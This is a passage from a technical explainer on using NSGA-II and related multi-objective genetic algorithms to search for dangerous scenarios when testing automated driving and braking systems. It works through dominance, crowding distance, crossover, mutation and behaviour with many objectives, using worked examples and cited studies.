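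Weighted sums miss the middle scenario because, on a graph, its point lies beyond the straight line between the other two, as seen from the ideal corner (0, 0). If it were at (0.4, 0.4), it would lie on the near side of the line and win for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012) calls the solutions that weighted sums can find *supported*, and points out that the share of unsupported ones determines how much such methods miss. A search that minimises a different single score, the larger of the two values, would choose the middle scenario, since 0.6 is less than 1.

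A summed score also hides what happened in a scenario. In *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a genetic search adds 10 points for a collision to three scores of up to 4 points each, for minimum distance, distance at the highest approach speed, and time to collision at that moment. A total of 12 can mean a collision with only 2 points from the other scores or a near miss with the maximum on all three, and the algorithm ranks the two equally. The score still guides the search reasonably well. *CORTEX-AVD* compares 18,000 simulations from the search with 18,000 random ones and reports significantly more high-risk scenarios from the search.

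*TESTNAV* (2026) tests a related use of dominance, searching for combinations of disturbances that damage a system's performance while changing its input as little as possible. It measures how quickly each method recovers the known Pareto front. In a case with a broad front, selection by dominance scored 0.704, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search on a single score. This supports the geometric argument, but the scores measure only recovery of the front, so they don't show that the method finds more failures.

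### Time to collision and jerk in emergency braking

Dominance is useful only if the objectives conflict, and it's easy to assume a conflict that exists only in a different problem. *Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization of AEB Systems* (Rigotti, Galbier and colleagues, 2025) uses NSGA-II to test an automatic emergency brake. The ego vehicle approaches a slower car from behind, and the search varies only the two speeds, 14 to 25 m/s for the ego vehicle and 0 to about 10 m/s for the car ahead. The search minimises the minimum time to collision and maximises jerk. It measures jerk by the 95th percentile, the level that the car stays below for 95 per cent of the run, so that a single spike in the data doesn't determine the score.

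Rigotti and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between collision risk and passenger discomfort. The designer of a braking system does face this trade-off, wanting both low risk and low jerk but having to give up some of one to get the other. A system that brakes early and gently is comfortable but often slows the car unnecessarily, while one that waits until the last moment has to brake hard.

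The tester in this study wants high risk and high jerk, and late, violent braking produces both. A higher closing speed should also shorten the time to collision and make the braking harsher, so the two objectives should agree over much of the range. The study found a front with several points, so they don't agree completely, but the conflict must come from how this brake behaves at different speeds and not from the general tension between safety and comfort.

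The study also compared NSGA-II with a sweep over a regular grid. The search used 120 simulations, a first population of 20 and five more rounds of 20, and the sweep used 529. (The paper gives the grid spacing as 0.25 m/s, but 529 is 23 × 23, which fits steps of 0.5 m/s.) Hypervolume measures how much of the objective space a front dominates, and it was 7.28 for the search and 7.35 for the sweep. The search therefore came within 1 per cent of the sweep's hypervolume with 77 per cent fewer simulations, though it took only 37 per cent less time (1,129 seconds against 1,800). With only two variables, however, a coarser sweep of 11 × 11 points would have needed about as many simulations as the search, and Rigotti and colleagues didn't try one.

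The valet parking objectives, closeness and speed, conflict because the parking software slows the car when a pedestrian is near. Scenarios in which the car is both very close and very fast are therefore hard to find. If the software did not react to pedestrians, some scenario would have the car hit one at its top speed of 3 m/s. That scenario would be the worst on both objectives and would dominate every less severe one.

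### Many interactions with few cars

Testers can also create a conflict on purpose. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents EVITA, a method for testing scenarios in which the same driving software controls every car. In one case, the software avoids a car that follows a preprogrammed path. When the software also drives that car, with the same start and destination, the two cars collide because each adjusts to the other.

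EVITA's search sets the number of cars, each car's starting position, initial speed and destination, and the timing of any traffic lights on the map. Its objectives are based on *interactions*, moments when a car changes its planned path, probably because of something nearby such as another car or a red light. EVITA tests two systems, FrenetiX and Apollo. FrenetiX, a motion planner, constantly recalculates its path, so EVITA adds up the distances between the positions in each plan and those in the previous one, and counts a change only if the total exceeds a threshold. For Apollo, EVITA reads the planner's messages, which include the reason for a change.

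NSGA-II then works with three objectives:

- the number of interactions, summed over all cars and all time steps (to be maximised)
- the difference from earlier scenarios (to be maximised)
- the number of cars (to be minimised)

For the second, EVITA sorts interactions into eight directions according to how the plan changed. "Backwards", for example, means that the new plan puts the car further back than the old one did. EVITA counts the interactions in each direction and calculates the distance between these counts and those of the most similar earlier scenario. If the new scenario has 4 backward and 3 leftward changes, and the earlier one had 1 and 7, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

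More cars generally mean more interactions, so the third objective, using fewer cars, conflicts with the first, producing more interactions. Without the third objective, the search could raise its score by crowding the road, and an engineer would have to work out which of eight cars caused a crash. Under dominance ranking, a scenario with two cars can survive alongside one with eight, provided that no other two-car scenario produces interactions that are as numerous and as varied. The first two objectives conflict much less, because a scenario with far more interactions than any earlier one is automatically far from all of them, even if the extra interactions are all the same kind of braking.

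Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier search for scenarios with several self-driving cars that uses the test oracles directly as its objectives. FrenetiX drove on five copies of real suburban roads and highways, with two to eight cars. Each run lasted three hours, and they repeated every experiment ten times. EVITA produced more interactions and more distinct types of collision than DoppelTest on all five roads, and more collisions in total on four. A collision's type combines the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle, which gives 968 possible types. Most of EVITA's scenarios had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight, though on two of the suburban roads both methods often used seven or eight.

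Apollo drove in a copy of a street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs, and with two to five cars:

| On Apollo | EVITA | DoppelTest |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Types of collision | 14 | 4 |
| Number of interactions | similar | similar |
| Variety of interactions | slightly lower | slightly higher |

EVITA also exposed more speeding and more failures at traffic lights, and slightly more failures at stop signs. It generated about 470 to 570 scenarios per run, and hardly any were invalid. The paper gives the time budget for these runs as 24 hours in one place and 12 hours in another. The reported time per scenario, 76 to 92 seconds, is consistent with 12 hours.

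Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this, but the Apollo results don't. On Apollo, EVITA's interactions were slightly less varied than DoppelTest's, yet it found more than three times as many types of collision, so something else must have helped. They didn't run EVITA with one of its objectives removed, which would have shown what each contributes. They accept that some changes counted as interactions on FrenetiX may have had another cause, although the samples they inspected suggested that this made little difference. EVITA's cars can start at speed, while DoppelTest's start from rest, but EVITA did equally well in repeat runs where all cars started from rest.

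### When objectives rise and fall together

A second objective adds nothing if it ranks scenarios in the same order as the first. For example, if the closing speed were always 5 m/s, time to collision would be the gap divided by 5, so the scenario with the smallest gap would also have the shortest time. That scenario would dominate all the others, and the Pareto front would be one point.

Real objectives are rarely so closely tied, but partial agreement is common. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that both time to collision and minimum distance fell when the ego vehicle drove faster than 30 km/h. The pedestrian-warning system may be an extreme case. Its car keeps a constant speed and the software only warns the driver, so nothing in the simulation prevents a collision. When the car hits a pedestrian head-on, distance and time to collision are both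 near zero, and the pedestrian has normally just crossed the acute warning area. In principle, one collision can be best on all three objectives, and many of the trade-offs in a population exist only because the search hasn't reached such a scenario yet.

Researchers have studied how conflict between objectives affects the set of solutions by using artificial problems in which they can set the correlation between objectives exactly. These problems have 18 yes-or-no variables, giving 262,144 possible solutions, few enough to check them all. Verel and colleagues found that the correlation changes the number of non-dominated solutions by several orders of magnitude, and Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization*, also saw the number fall as the correlation rose. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated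 Objectives* (2012) counts the solutions that no immediate neighbour dominates, which are hard to improve on by a small step. For a moderately difficult problem with two objectives, the average count fell from 82,093 (nearly a third of all solutions) when the objectives strongly conflicted, at a correlation of −0.9, to 672 (about one in 400) when they strongly agreed, at +0.9.

Agreement between objectives therefore makes the search easier, but it also reduces variety, because a front that has shrunk to a small area no longer keeps different kinds of danger in the population. In the driving experiments in *EpiTESTER* (2023), minimum distance correlated very highly with some measures and hardly at all with others. The paper sensibly suggests adding up the objectives that agree and using an algorithm such as NSGA-II for those that don't. This also keeps the number of objectives down, which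 helps because NSGA-II works less well with more than three.

A tester following this rule should calculate the correlation among dangerous scenarios rather than across the whole search space. The two measures will seem to agree in most random scenarios, because the pedestrian is far away and the time to collision is long, but they may conflict sharply among the near misses, where most of the search takes place.

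### Reading a front

Suppose a search on the valet parking scenario ends with these four non-dominated results (again invented):

| Closest distance (m) | Car speed at that moment (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 |

The two ends of the Pareto front show the worst case the search found for each danger alone. In one, the car came within 10 cm of a pedestrian at a crawl, and in the other it passed at full speed 2.5 m away. The points in between show how much the software slows the car as the gap shrinks. If an updated version of the software produced 1.8 m/s at 0.4 m, it would have become less cautious at close range. The front has no points between 0.9 and 2.5 m, which might mean that none are possible or only that the search hasn't tried them.

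These four scenarios are not necessarily failures. All of them pass if the oracle reports a failure only when the car comes within 0.5 m at more than 1.5 m/s. For their 2018 study of an emergency brake, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues took the oracle's limits from the system's specification. Their oracle reports a failure only when the pedestrian is less than 50 cm from the area that the system monitors, the software's confidence that it has detected a pedestrian is above 50 per cent, and the car still hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. A scenario that meets such limits may still not reveal a defect if no driver could have avoided the crash.

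If the oracle only sets limits on the objectives themselves, though, as in the valet parking example, the front does show whether the search found any failures. Any scenario that dominates a failing one is at least as close and at least as fast, so it fails too. At least one failure is therefore on the front whenever the search has found any. If all four scenarios on the front pass, then every scenario the search tried passed.

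The pedestrian-warning objectives give no such assurance. The system is required to show the correct alert, but all three objectives measure only how much danger the pedestrian is in. The system might warn correctly in every scenario on the front and miss a pedestrian in one that the algorithm discarded because the car was a few metres further away. A tester using objectives like these has to apply the oracle to every simulation and keep the results, even for discarded scenarios.

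## How NSGA-II produces one generation of scenarios

NSGA-II replaced an earlier algorithm, NSGA, which Srinivas and Deb published in 1994. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) lists three complaints about NSGA: it sorted slowly, it could lose good solutions after finding them, and the user had to choose a parameter that kept the solutions apart.

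Each generation of NSGA-II starts with N parents, which already have objective values, and N offspring, which the simulator has just run. The algorithm merges the two groups, keeps the best N of the 2N scenarios, and breeds N new offspring from those. The simulator does not rerun the parents, so each generation requires N evaluations rather than 2N.

This invented example uses a population of four, which is small enough to work through by hand. The parents are A, E, F and H, and the offspring are B, C, D and G. The search minimises the car's closest distance to the pedestrian and maximises the car's speed at that moment.

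| Scenario | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | none | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.8 | none | 1 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.4 | none | 1 |
| D | 3.5 | 2.8 | none | 1 |
| E | 1.4 | 2.1 | none | 1 |
| F | 2.5 | 2.0 | C, E | 2 |
| G | 4.0 | 2.6 | D | 2 |
| H | 3.0 | 1.2 | B, C, E, F | 3 |

### Sorting into fronts

The last column shows the result of *non-dominated sorting*. The first front contains every scenario that no other scenario dominates, here A, B, C, D and E. With those five set aside, nothing dominates F or G, so they form the second front. Only H remains, and it forms the third front.

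A simple program would repeat all the comparisons for each front. In the worst case, where every front has a single member, the work grows as MN³ for M objectives. Deb and colleagues instead compare each pair of scenarios once, and store for each scenario a count of the others that dominate it and a list of the ones it dominates. F starts with a count of 2, G with 1 and H with 4. Scenarios with a count of zero go into the first front, and the program then goes through their lists, subtracting one from the count of each scenario it finds. The lists of C and E bring F's count to zero and D's list does the same for G, so F and G go into the second front. The lists of B, C and E reduce H's count to 1. When the program processes F's list, H's count drops to zero and H goes into the third front.

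This reduces the work to the order of MN² but uses more memory. The saving matters if the objectives are quick to compute, but hardly matters in driving tests. A computer can compare the 4,950 pairs among 50 parents and 50 offspring in a fraction of a second. Simulating the 50 offspring at two minutes each, as in the pedestrian-warning study, takes 100 minutes on one machine.

### Cutting the last front by crowding distance

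NSGA-II fills the four places in the next population one front at a time. If the first front had two members, both would get a place and the other two places would go to scenarios from the second front. Here the first front has five members, so the algorithm drops the one with the smallest *crowding distance*, which measures how far a scenario's objective values lie from those of its neighbours on the same front.

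To calculate it, the program sorts the front by each objective in turn. The scenarios at the two ends of the list get an infinite crowding distance. For any other scenario i, the value is

d(i) = Σₘ |fₘ(i + 1) − fₘ(i − 1)| / (fₘ,max − fₘ,min)

where i − 1 and i + 1 are the neighbours of i in the list for objective m, and the denominator is the range of that objective. With two objectives, this is the width plus the height of the rectangle that has the two neighbours at opposite corners. Distances on the example front run from 0.5 to 3.5 m, a range of 3.0, and speeds from 1.0 to 2.8 m/s, a range of 1.8.

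| Scenario | Distance part | Speed part | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | infinite |
| B | (1.4 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.30 | (2.1 − 1.0) / 1.8 = 0.61 | 0.91 |
| E | (2.0 − 1.0) / 3.0 = 0.33 | (2.4 − 1.8) / 1.8 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | (3.5 − 1.4) / 3.0 = 0.70 | (2.8 − 2.1) / 1.8 = 0.39 | 1.09 |
| D | | | infinite |

E has the smallest value, so the algorithm drops it, and the next population is A, B, C and D.

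Dividing by the range keeps the units from affecting the result. An earlier technical report on the algorithm, *A Fast and Elitist Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2000), left this step out. Without it, E comes last whether speeds are in metres per second or kilometres per hour, but C is less crowded than B in metres per second (2.8 against 2.0) and more crowded in kilometres per hour (4.6 against 4.9).

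### Choosing the parents

The algorithm now chooses parents from the four survivors. In a *binary tournament* it draws two scenarios at random and picks the one from the better front. If both are on the same front, it picks the one with the larger crowding distance. It repeats this until it has enough parents, and it can pick the same scenario more than once.

All four survivors are on the first front, so crowding distance decides every tournament, with ties between A and D broken at random. If the program can draw the same scenario twice, there are 16 equally likely draws. On average, A and D win six each, C wins three and B wins one. A and D, the two ends of the front, therefore supply three quarters of the parents. In A, a car moving at walking pace nearly touches the pedestrian, while in D a fast car is 3.5 m away. A tester looking for cars that are both close and fast would probably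 prefer B or C as parents.

The effect is much weaker in a population of realistic size. If 50 scenarios share a front, the two at its ends together win about 8 per cent of the tournaments, compared with 4 per cent if winners were picked at random.

### Simulated binary crossover

Older genetic algorithms stored numbers as strings of zeros and ones and swapped the ends of two strings. For example, swapping the last three digits of 1010101 (85) and 0110011 (51) gives 1010011 (83) and 0110101 (53). The average is still 68, but the gap has shrunk from 34 to 30. In *Simulated Binary Crossover for Continuous Search Space*, Deb and Agrawal (1995) worked out how often such swaps narrow or widen the gap and designed an operator that does roughly the same to decimal numbers.

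The operator depends on a *spread factor* β, the gap between the children divided by the gap between the parents. For parents p₁ and p₂, the children are

c₁ = ½[(1 + β)p₁ + (1 − β)p₂]

c₂ = ½[(1 − β)p₁ + (1 + β)p₂]

If β is 1, the children equal the parents. A smaller β puts them between the parents, and a larger one puts them outside. The program draws β at random from the density 0.5(η + 1)βᵑ for β up to 1 and 0.5(η + 1)/βᵑ⁺² above 1. Half of the probability lies on each side. In practice it draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

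β = (2u)^(1/(η+1)) if u ≤ 0.5, and β = [1/(2(1 − u))]^(1/(η+1)) otherwise.

The constant η, the *distribution index*, controls how closely children resemble their parents. The following table applies the formula to two valet parking scenarios with car speeds of 1.8 and 0.9 m/s.

| u | η | β | Children's car speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.74 | 1.68 and 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.96 | 1.78 and 0.92 |
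| 0.9 | 2 | 1.71 | 2.12 and 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1.08 | 1.84 and 0.86 |

With η = 20, about 88 per cent of draws change the gap by less than a tenth, compared with only 26 per cent with η = 2. Deb and Agrawal found that values of η between 2 and 5 most closely imitate the old string-swapping operator. The usual choice of 20, which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also made for the pedestrian-warning system, therefore tends to change the gap much less than that operator does.

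The program draws a new u for each search variable, so one child can take its car speed mostly from one parent and its start time mostly from the other. The gap between the children is a multiple of the gap between their parents, so crossover makes large changes early on, when parents differ widely, and smaller ones as the population converges. But crossover can't restore variety that the population has lost. If every surviving scenario has a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s, crossover gives every child that speed too.

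A child can also fall outside the permitted range, and Ben Abdessalem and colleagues clamp such values. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided NSGA-II Enhanced with Gray Relational Coefficient for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a bounded form of the operator that avoids the problem by limiting β. Car speeds in the valet parking study must be at least 0.3 m/s, so for parents at 0.9 and 1.8 m/s, the slower child's β can be at most 1 + 2 × (0.9 − 0.3)/(1.8 − 0.9) = 2.33, which puts the child at 0.3 m/s.

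### Polynomial mutation

Mutation supplies the new values that crossover can't. *Polynomial mutation* moves a variable by δ times the width of its range. *EvoGrad* (2025) gives the formula as

δ = (2u)^(1/(η+1)) − 1 if u < 0.5, and δ = 1 − [2(1 − u)]^(1/(η+1)) otherwise,

with u again drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The η here is a separate index from the one for crossover, though it works in the same way. Take a pedestrian who sets off after 2.5 seconds, in a range of 0 to 5. With u = 0.2 and η = 20, δ is −0.043 and the start time becomes 2.29 seconds. With η = 2 it becomes 1.18 seconds. The average step, ignoring direction, is 1/(η + 2) of the range, or about 4.5 per cent for η = 20. Unlike a crossover step, it stays the same size however similar the population has become.

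Not every implementation uses this operator. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues add a random amount from a normal distribution instead.

The settings also differ between software libraries. The table compares those in the 2000 report with the defaults in two manual pages, the European Space Agency's *Non dominated sorting genetic algorithm (NSGA-II)* and R Documentation's *nsga2*, which covers the statistics language R.

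| | Crossover index | Mutation index | Crossover probability | Mutation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deb and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 0.9 | 1/n for n variables |
| ESA | 10 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| R Documentation | 15 | 25 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The mutation probabilities make the largest difference. A valet parking scenario has three variables, so a rate of 1/n changes one of them on average. If the rate of 0.01 also applies to each variable separately, only about 3 per cent of children mutate, and an index of 50 keeps those changes small. A tester who accepts these defaults relies almost entirely on crossover, which matters when the search starts with few scenarios.

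Deb and colleagues write that they chose reasonable values and made no effort to find the best ones. One of their tests suggests that the choice can matter. The test used an artificial problem with ten variables and about 8 × 10¹¹ false fronts on which a search can get stuck. Lowering the mutation index from 20 to 10 cut the average distance from the true front from 0.513 to 0.030, because mutation then took larger steps, which let the search jump from one false front to a better one. Driving software may have far fewer false fronts, but a failure that occurs only for a narrow band of start times, far from the scenarios in the population, is similarly hard to reach with small steps.

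### The failure that selection discards

So far the example has had no test oracle, because NSGA-II doesn't use one. Suppose we add an oracle that reports a failure when the car comes within 1.5 m of the pedestrian at more than 2.0 m/s. A and B are too slow to count as failures, C, D and G are too far away, and F and H are both, though F is only slightly too slow. The only failure is E, at 1.4 m and 2.1 m/s, which selection has just discarded.

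Scenario E, a failure, is on the Pareto front of the eight scenarios. When the oracle only sets limits on the objectives, at least one of any failures must be on the front. But the front has five members and the population holds only four, so E is dropped. A tester who looks at the final population sees four passes and may conclude that the search found no failures.

E was at a disadvantage because it was in the middle of the front. Crowding distance always protects the two ends but gives the middle no special treatment. An oracle that combines two limits, however, tends to pick out failures in the middle, where scenarios are fairly bad on both objectives.

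Testers therefore need an *archive* of every scenario the search has evaluated, with its parameter settings, its objective values and the oracle's verdict. Keeping one takes almost no extra computation or storage, because the search has already run the simulations. In the valet parking study, the archive would be a table of 2,000 rows per run. Testers can also use it to try a stricter or looser oracle later without running the simulator again.

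The archive should also include the scenarios that pass. Sorokin and colleagues designed OpenSBT to write all its tests to a file, both passes and failures, and to fit a decision tree that shows which settings lead to failure. In one demonstration with an emergency brake, the tree identified car speeds below 8.33 m/s. Failures alone could not support such a rule, because passing tests are needed to locate where the failures stop.

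The "archive" in Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' pseudocode for NSGA-II is, despite its name, just the set of survivors, so it would not include E. The program empties and refills it in every generation.

A tester could also try to keep E in the population. Deb and colleagues extended NSGA-II to problems with constraints by changing the definition of dominance. A solution that meets the constraints dominates one that doesn't, and between two that don't, the one with the smaller total violation dominates. They did this to avoid unusable designs, and testers could use the rule to avoid impossible scenarios. They could also make failing the oracle the constraint. E would then rank first, B second because it is only 0.2 m/s too slow, and C third because it is 0.5 m too far away. D, which is 2 m too far away, would drop out of the population.

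This draws the search towards failures, but it has drawbacks. The total violation adds metres to metres per second, so the ranking of passing scenarios again depends on units or weights. The population may also gather around the first failure found. Once there are more failures than places in the population, selection again discards some of them, so the tester still needs the archive.

### What elitism guarantees

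*Elitism* means that an algorithm carries its best solutions over into the next generation. NSGA-II is elitist because it merges parents with their offspring before selection, so a parent survives unless enough better or less crowded scenarios replace it. An algorithm that replaced all parents with their offspring could lose its most dangerous near miss if the offspring were less dangerous.

Elitism preserves the scenario with the smallest distance and the one with the highest speed. Both always get an infinite crowding distance on the first front, so the best value found for each objective never gets worse, although ties can break this rule in a very small population. The other scenarios on the first front are guaranteed to survive only if the whole front fits into the population.

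NSGA-II discarded E even though E was a parent and the algorithm is elitist. As a result, the middle of the front can get worse. Suppose a later child comes within 1.6 m at 2.05 m/s. E would dominate it, being both closer and faster, but E is no longer in the population. None of A, B, C and D dominates the child, so it joins the first front. The search may then keep a harmless scenario in a part of the front where it once had a failure.

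Losses of this kind can persist for a very long time. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm (NSGA-II)*, discuss OneMinMax, a benchmark in which solutions are strings of zeros and ones and the two objectives are to maximise the number of zeros and the number of ones. Every string is non-dominated, so only the spread of solutions matters. If the population size equals the number of points on the front, the algorithm almost certainly leaves a constant fraction of the front uncovered for a number of generations that grows exponentially with the length of the string. It keeps finding missing points and losing others. In experiments, about 20 per cent of the front was missing on OneMinMax and about 40 per cent on a second benchmark.

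Elitism also keeps parents without simulating them again. If the simulator gives slightly different results from run to run, a scenario that scored well by chance can stay in the population indefinitely.

### Similar results from different causes

NSGA-II calculates crowding distance from objective values alone, not from the settings that produced them. Suppose the pedestrian in the valet parking scenario has to walk 3 m to reach the car's path. A pedestrian who sets off immediately at 0.6 m/s gets there after 5 seconds, and so does one who waits 3 seconds and then walks at 1.5 m/s. The car might pass both at the same distance and speed. The two scenarios would then count as duplicates in the crowding distance calculation, even though an engineer would consider them different tests because the detector has much less time in the second to detect that the pedestrian is moving.

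When a scenario has a duplicate, the algorithm can remove both copies. Suppose that in the example, H is replaced by a scenario B′ that has exactly B's values, 1.0 m and 1.8 m/s, but different settings. The first front now has six members for four places. B and B′ are each other's neighbours, so their crowding distances fall to 0.61 and 0.30 (or 0.33 and 0.58, depending on how the program orders ties). The algorithm removes the two members with the lowest distances, which are B and B′, and E happens to survive with 0.67. Removing one copy would have been enough to eliminate the duplication.

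The cause is that NSGA-II calculates the crowding distances once and then removes as many scenarios as it has to. If the program updated the values after each removal, B would go back to 0.91 as soon as B′ had gone, and E would be the next to leave. Kukkonen and Deb proposed this change in 2006, and Zheng and Doerr analysed it. They ran both versions on OneMinMax with strings of 601 digits and measured the largest gap between neighbouring solutions on the front:

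| Population size | Best possible gap | Standard NSGA-II | With updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 3 | about 8 | 3 |
| 151 | 5 | about 15 | 5 or 6 |
| 76 | 9 | about 26 | typically 11 |

With two objectives, removing a solution changes the crowding distance of at most four others, so updating the distances after each removal takes little computation and a tester has little reason to skip it.

Another remedy is to produce a single child per generation, so that the algorithm has to remove only one scenario at a time. Alghouass, Doerr and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* that this also avoids the problem. It suits driving tests less well, though. OpenSBT, for example, can send a batch of scenarios to several copies of the CARLA simulator at once, and most of them would sit idle if the search waited for each result before producing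 the next child.

Alghouass and colleagues also compare NSGA-II with SPEA2, a 2001 algorithm that compares solutions by their distance to their nearest neighbour, then to their second nearest, and so on. They prove that a simple version of SPEA2 reaches a perfectly even spread on OneMinMax in reasonable time, while NSGA-II can get stuck just short of one, even when it produces one child at a time. However, an even spread doesn't guarantee that failures are kept. In the original example, B and E are each other's nearest neighbours, but E's second-nearest neighbour is closer than B's, so SPEA2 would also have dropped E.

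All these variants measure spread over objective values. Deb and colleagues mention that one can calculate crowding distance over the parameters instead, but didn't do so in their experiments. That would separate the early, slow pedestrian from the late, fast one. Crowding distance would apply only within a front, though, so a scenario with unusual settings but mild results would still lose its place.

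## What happens with more than three objectives

As a tester adds objectives, dominance settles fewer of the comparisons between scenarios, until crowding distance makes nearly every decision.

### Why dominance weakens

Take two random scenarios with m independent objectives and ignore ties. The first is more dangerous than the second on any one objective with probability ½, so it is more dangerous on all m with probability (½)ᵐ. The same holds for the second, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (½)ᵐ = 2¹⁻ᵐ. The same assumptions give the average size of the first front when 50 parents and 50 offspring are all random:

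| Objectives | Chance that one of two scenarios dominates the other | Average size of the first front, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 5 | 6% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 94 |

With two objectives, the first front fills about 5 of the 50 places in the next population, and later fronts fill the rest. With ten, the first front contains about 94 scenarios for the same 50 places, so dominance eliminates only about six.

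These figures are for a random initial population, and the non-dominated share rises as the population evolves. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) cites experiments by Purshouse and Fleming in which that share quickly reached 100 per cent and few new solutions dominated existing ones. The figures also assume that objectives are independent, which real ones are not. Seven measures that mostly agree may behave like two or three, while conflicting measures make dominance even rarer than in the table.

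### Why crowding distance is a poor substitute

On a front with two objectives, a scenario that is better than another on one objective must be worse on the other. Sorting by the second objective therefore reverses the order given by the first, and each scenario keeps the same neighbours. With three or more objectives, a scenario can have different neighbours in each sorted list, and its neighbours in one list may have very different values on the other objectives.

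Zheng and Doerr give an example with four objectives, all to be maximised:

| Solution | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| Q | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| R | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| S | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| T | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P and Q are nearly identical, as are R and S, and T is far from all of them. But T lies between P and Q on f₁ and f₂, and between R and S on f₃ and f₄. Each objective therefore adds only 2/101 to T's crowding distance, for a total of 0.08, while the other four solutions get at least 0.98 from every objective. NSGA-II would drop T first, although dropping P or Q would lose almost nothing. In a driving test, T would be a scenario that is fairly bad on every objective. An oracle with several limits tends to find failures in such scenarios.

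The infinite values at the ends of the lists are also a problem, because with seven objectives they can protect up to 14 scenarios. That is more than a quarter of a population of 50, and some of those scenarios may be extreme on one measure and harmless otherwise.

### What mathematicians have proved

Running-time theory studies how many evaluations an algorithm needs before its population contains every point on the Pareto front, using artificial problems whose front is known. The simplest of these problems is OneMinMax, which counts the zeros and ones in a string of length n.

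The results are good for two objectives. If the population size N is at least four times the size of the front, NSGA-II covers the front of OneMinMax in an average number of evaluations that grows no faster than N × n × log n. For a harder problem, which counts the ones at the start of the string and the zeros at the end, the bound is N × n². The factor of four comes from solutions that tie at the same point on the front. At each point, at least one and at most four solutions have a positive crowding distance, so a population of that size has room for all of them.

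To get four objectives, Zheng and Doerr cut the string in half and count the zeros and ones in each half. With 40 digits, the front has 21 × 21 = 441 points. Now 21 points share each value of the first objective, but only the two solutions at the ends of each group of ties gain crowding distance from that objective. Across all four objectives, at most 168 solutions can have a positive crowding distance. A population of 1,764, four times the size of the front, becomes 3,528 after breeding, so at least 3,360 solutions have a crowding distance of zero, and the algorithm deletes about half of those at random. A point on the front that is represented by only one such solution has a roughly even chance of being lost in each generation.

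Zheng and Doerr prove that, as a result, the population almost certainly misses a constant fraction of the front for a number of generations that grows exponentially with the size of the front. This is true for three or more objectives, even if the population is any fixed number of times larger than the front. In their experiments with three objectives, a population of 7,056 had found on average only 291 of 441 points after 1,000 generations, even counting the offspring. With four objectives, a very simple algorithm that keeps one solution for every non-dominated set of values covered the front in about 88,400 evaluations, while NSGA-II had not covered it after 1.76 million. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends the negative result to this harder problem for four or more objectives.

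These proofs don't reliably predict results in driving tests, because they depend on large numbers of exact ties, which are common when objectives count digits and rare when they measure metres and seconds. They also concern finding the whole front, which a tester seldom needs. The example with T is more worrying because it involves no random deletion and applies equally to continuous measurements. Three objectives can work in practice, as they did for EVITA.

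### Two repairs to NSGA-II

Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*, change only how the algorithm breaks ties in crowding distance. Instead of deleting tied solutions at random, it keeps them as evenly as possible from all the different sets of objective values. For the three-objective OneMinMax with 40 digits, they prove that a population of at least 607 finds the full front within about 96,000 generations on average. This upper limit is generous, but it grows polynomially with the length of the string, not exponentially. The rule does little for driving tests, however, because it acts only on ties and would still drop T.

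Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, redefine the crowding distance. Their version still sorts the front by each objective in turn, from best to worst. It then compares a solution with each solution above it in the list, adds up the differences on all the objectives (each divided by that objective's range), and takes the smallest total. A solution's *truthful crowding distance* is the sum of these minimums over all the lists. The first solution in each list gets an infinite value.

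T differs from each of the other solutions by a total of 202 units, or 2.0 after dividing by the range of 101, so its value rises from 0.08 to 8. That is more than any finite value the others can have. But with only five solutions, all four of the others may be first in some list, depending on how the program orders ties, and T would still be removed. This matters less in a larger population, and seven objectives protect at most seven scenarios instead of 14.

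Zheng, Gao and Doerr prove that NSGA-II with this distance covers the Pareto fronts of the standard test problems in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives. For OneMinMax, they prove this with a population no larger than the front. The distance takes longer to calculate than the original one, but the time is of no higher order than for non-dominated sorting, so it is negligible next to a two-minute simulation.

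### NSGA-III and its reference directions

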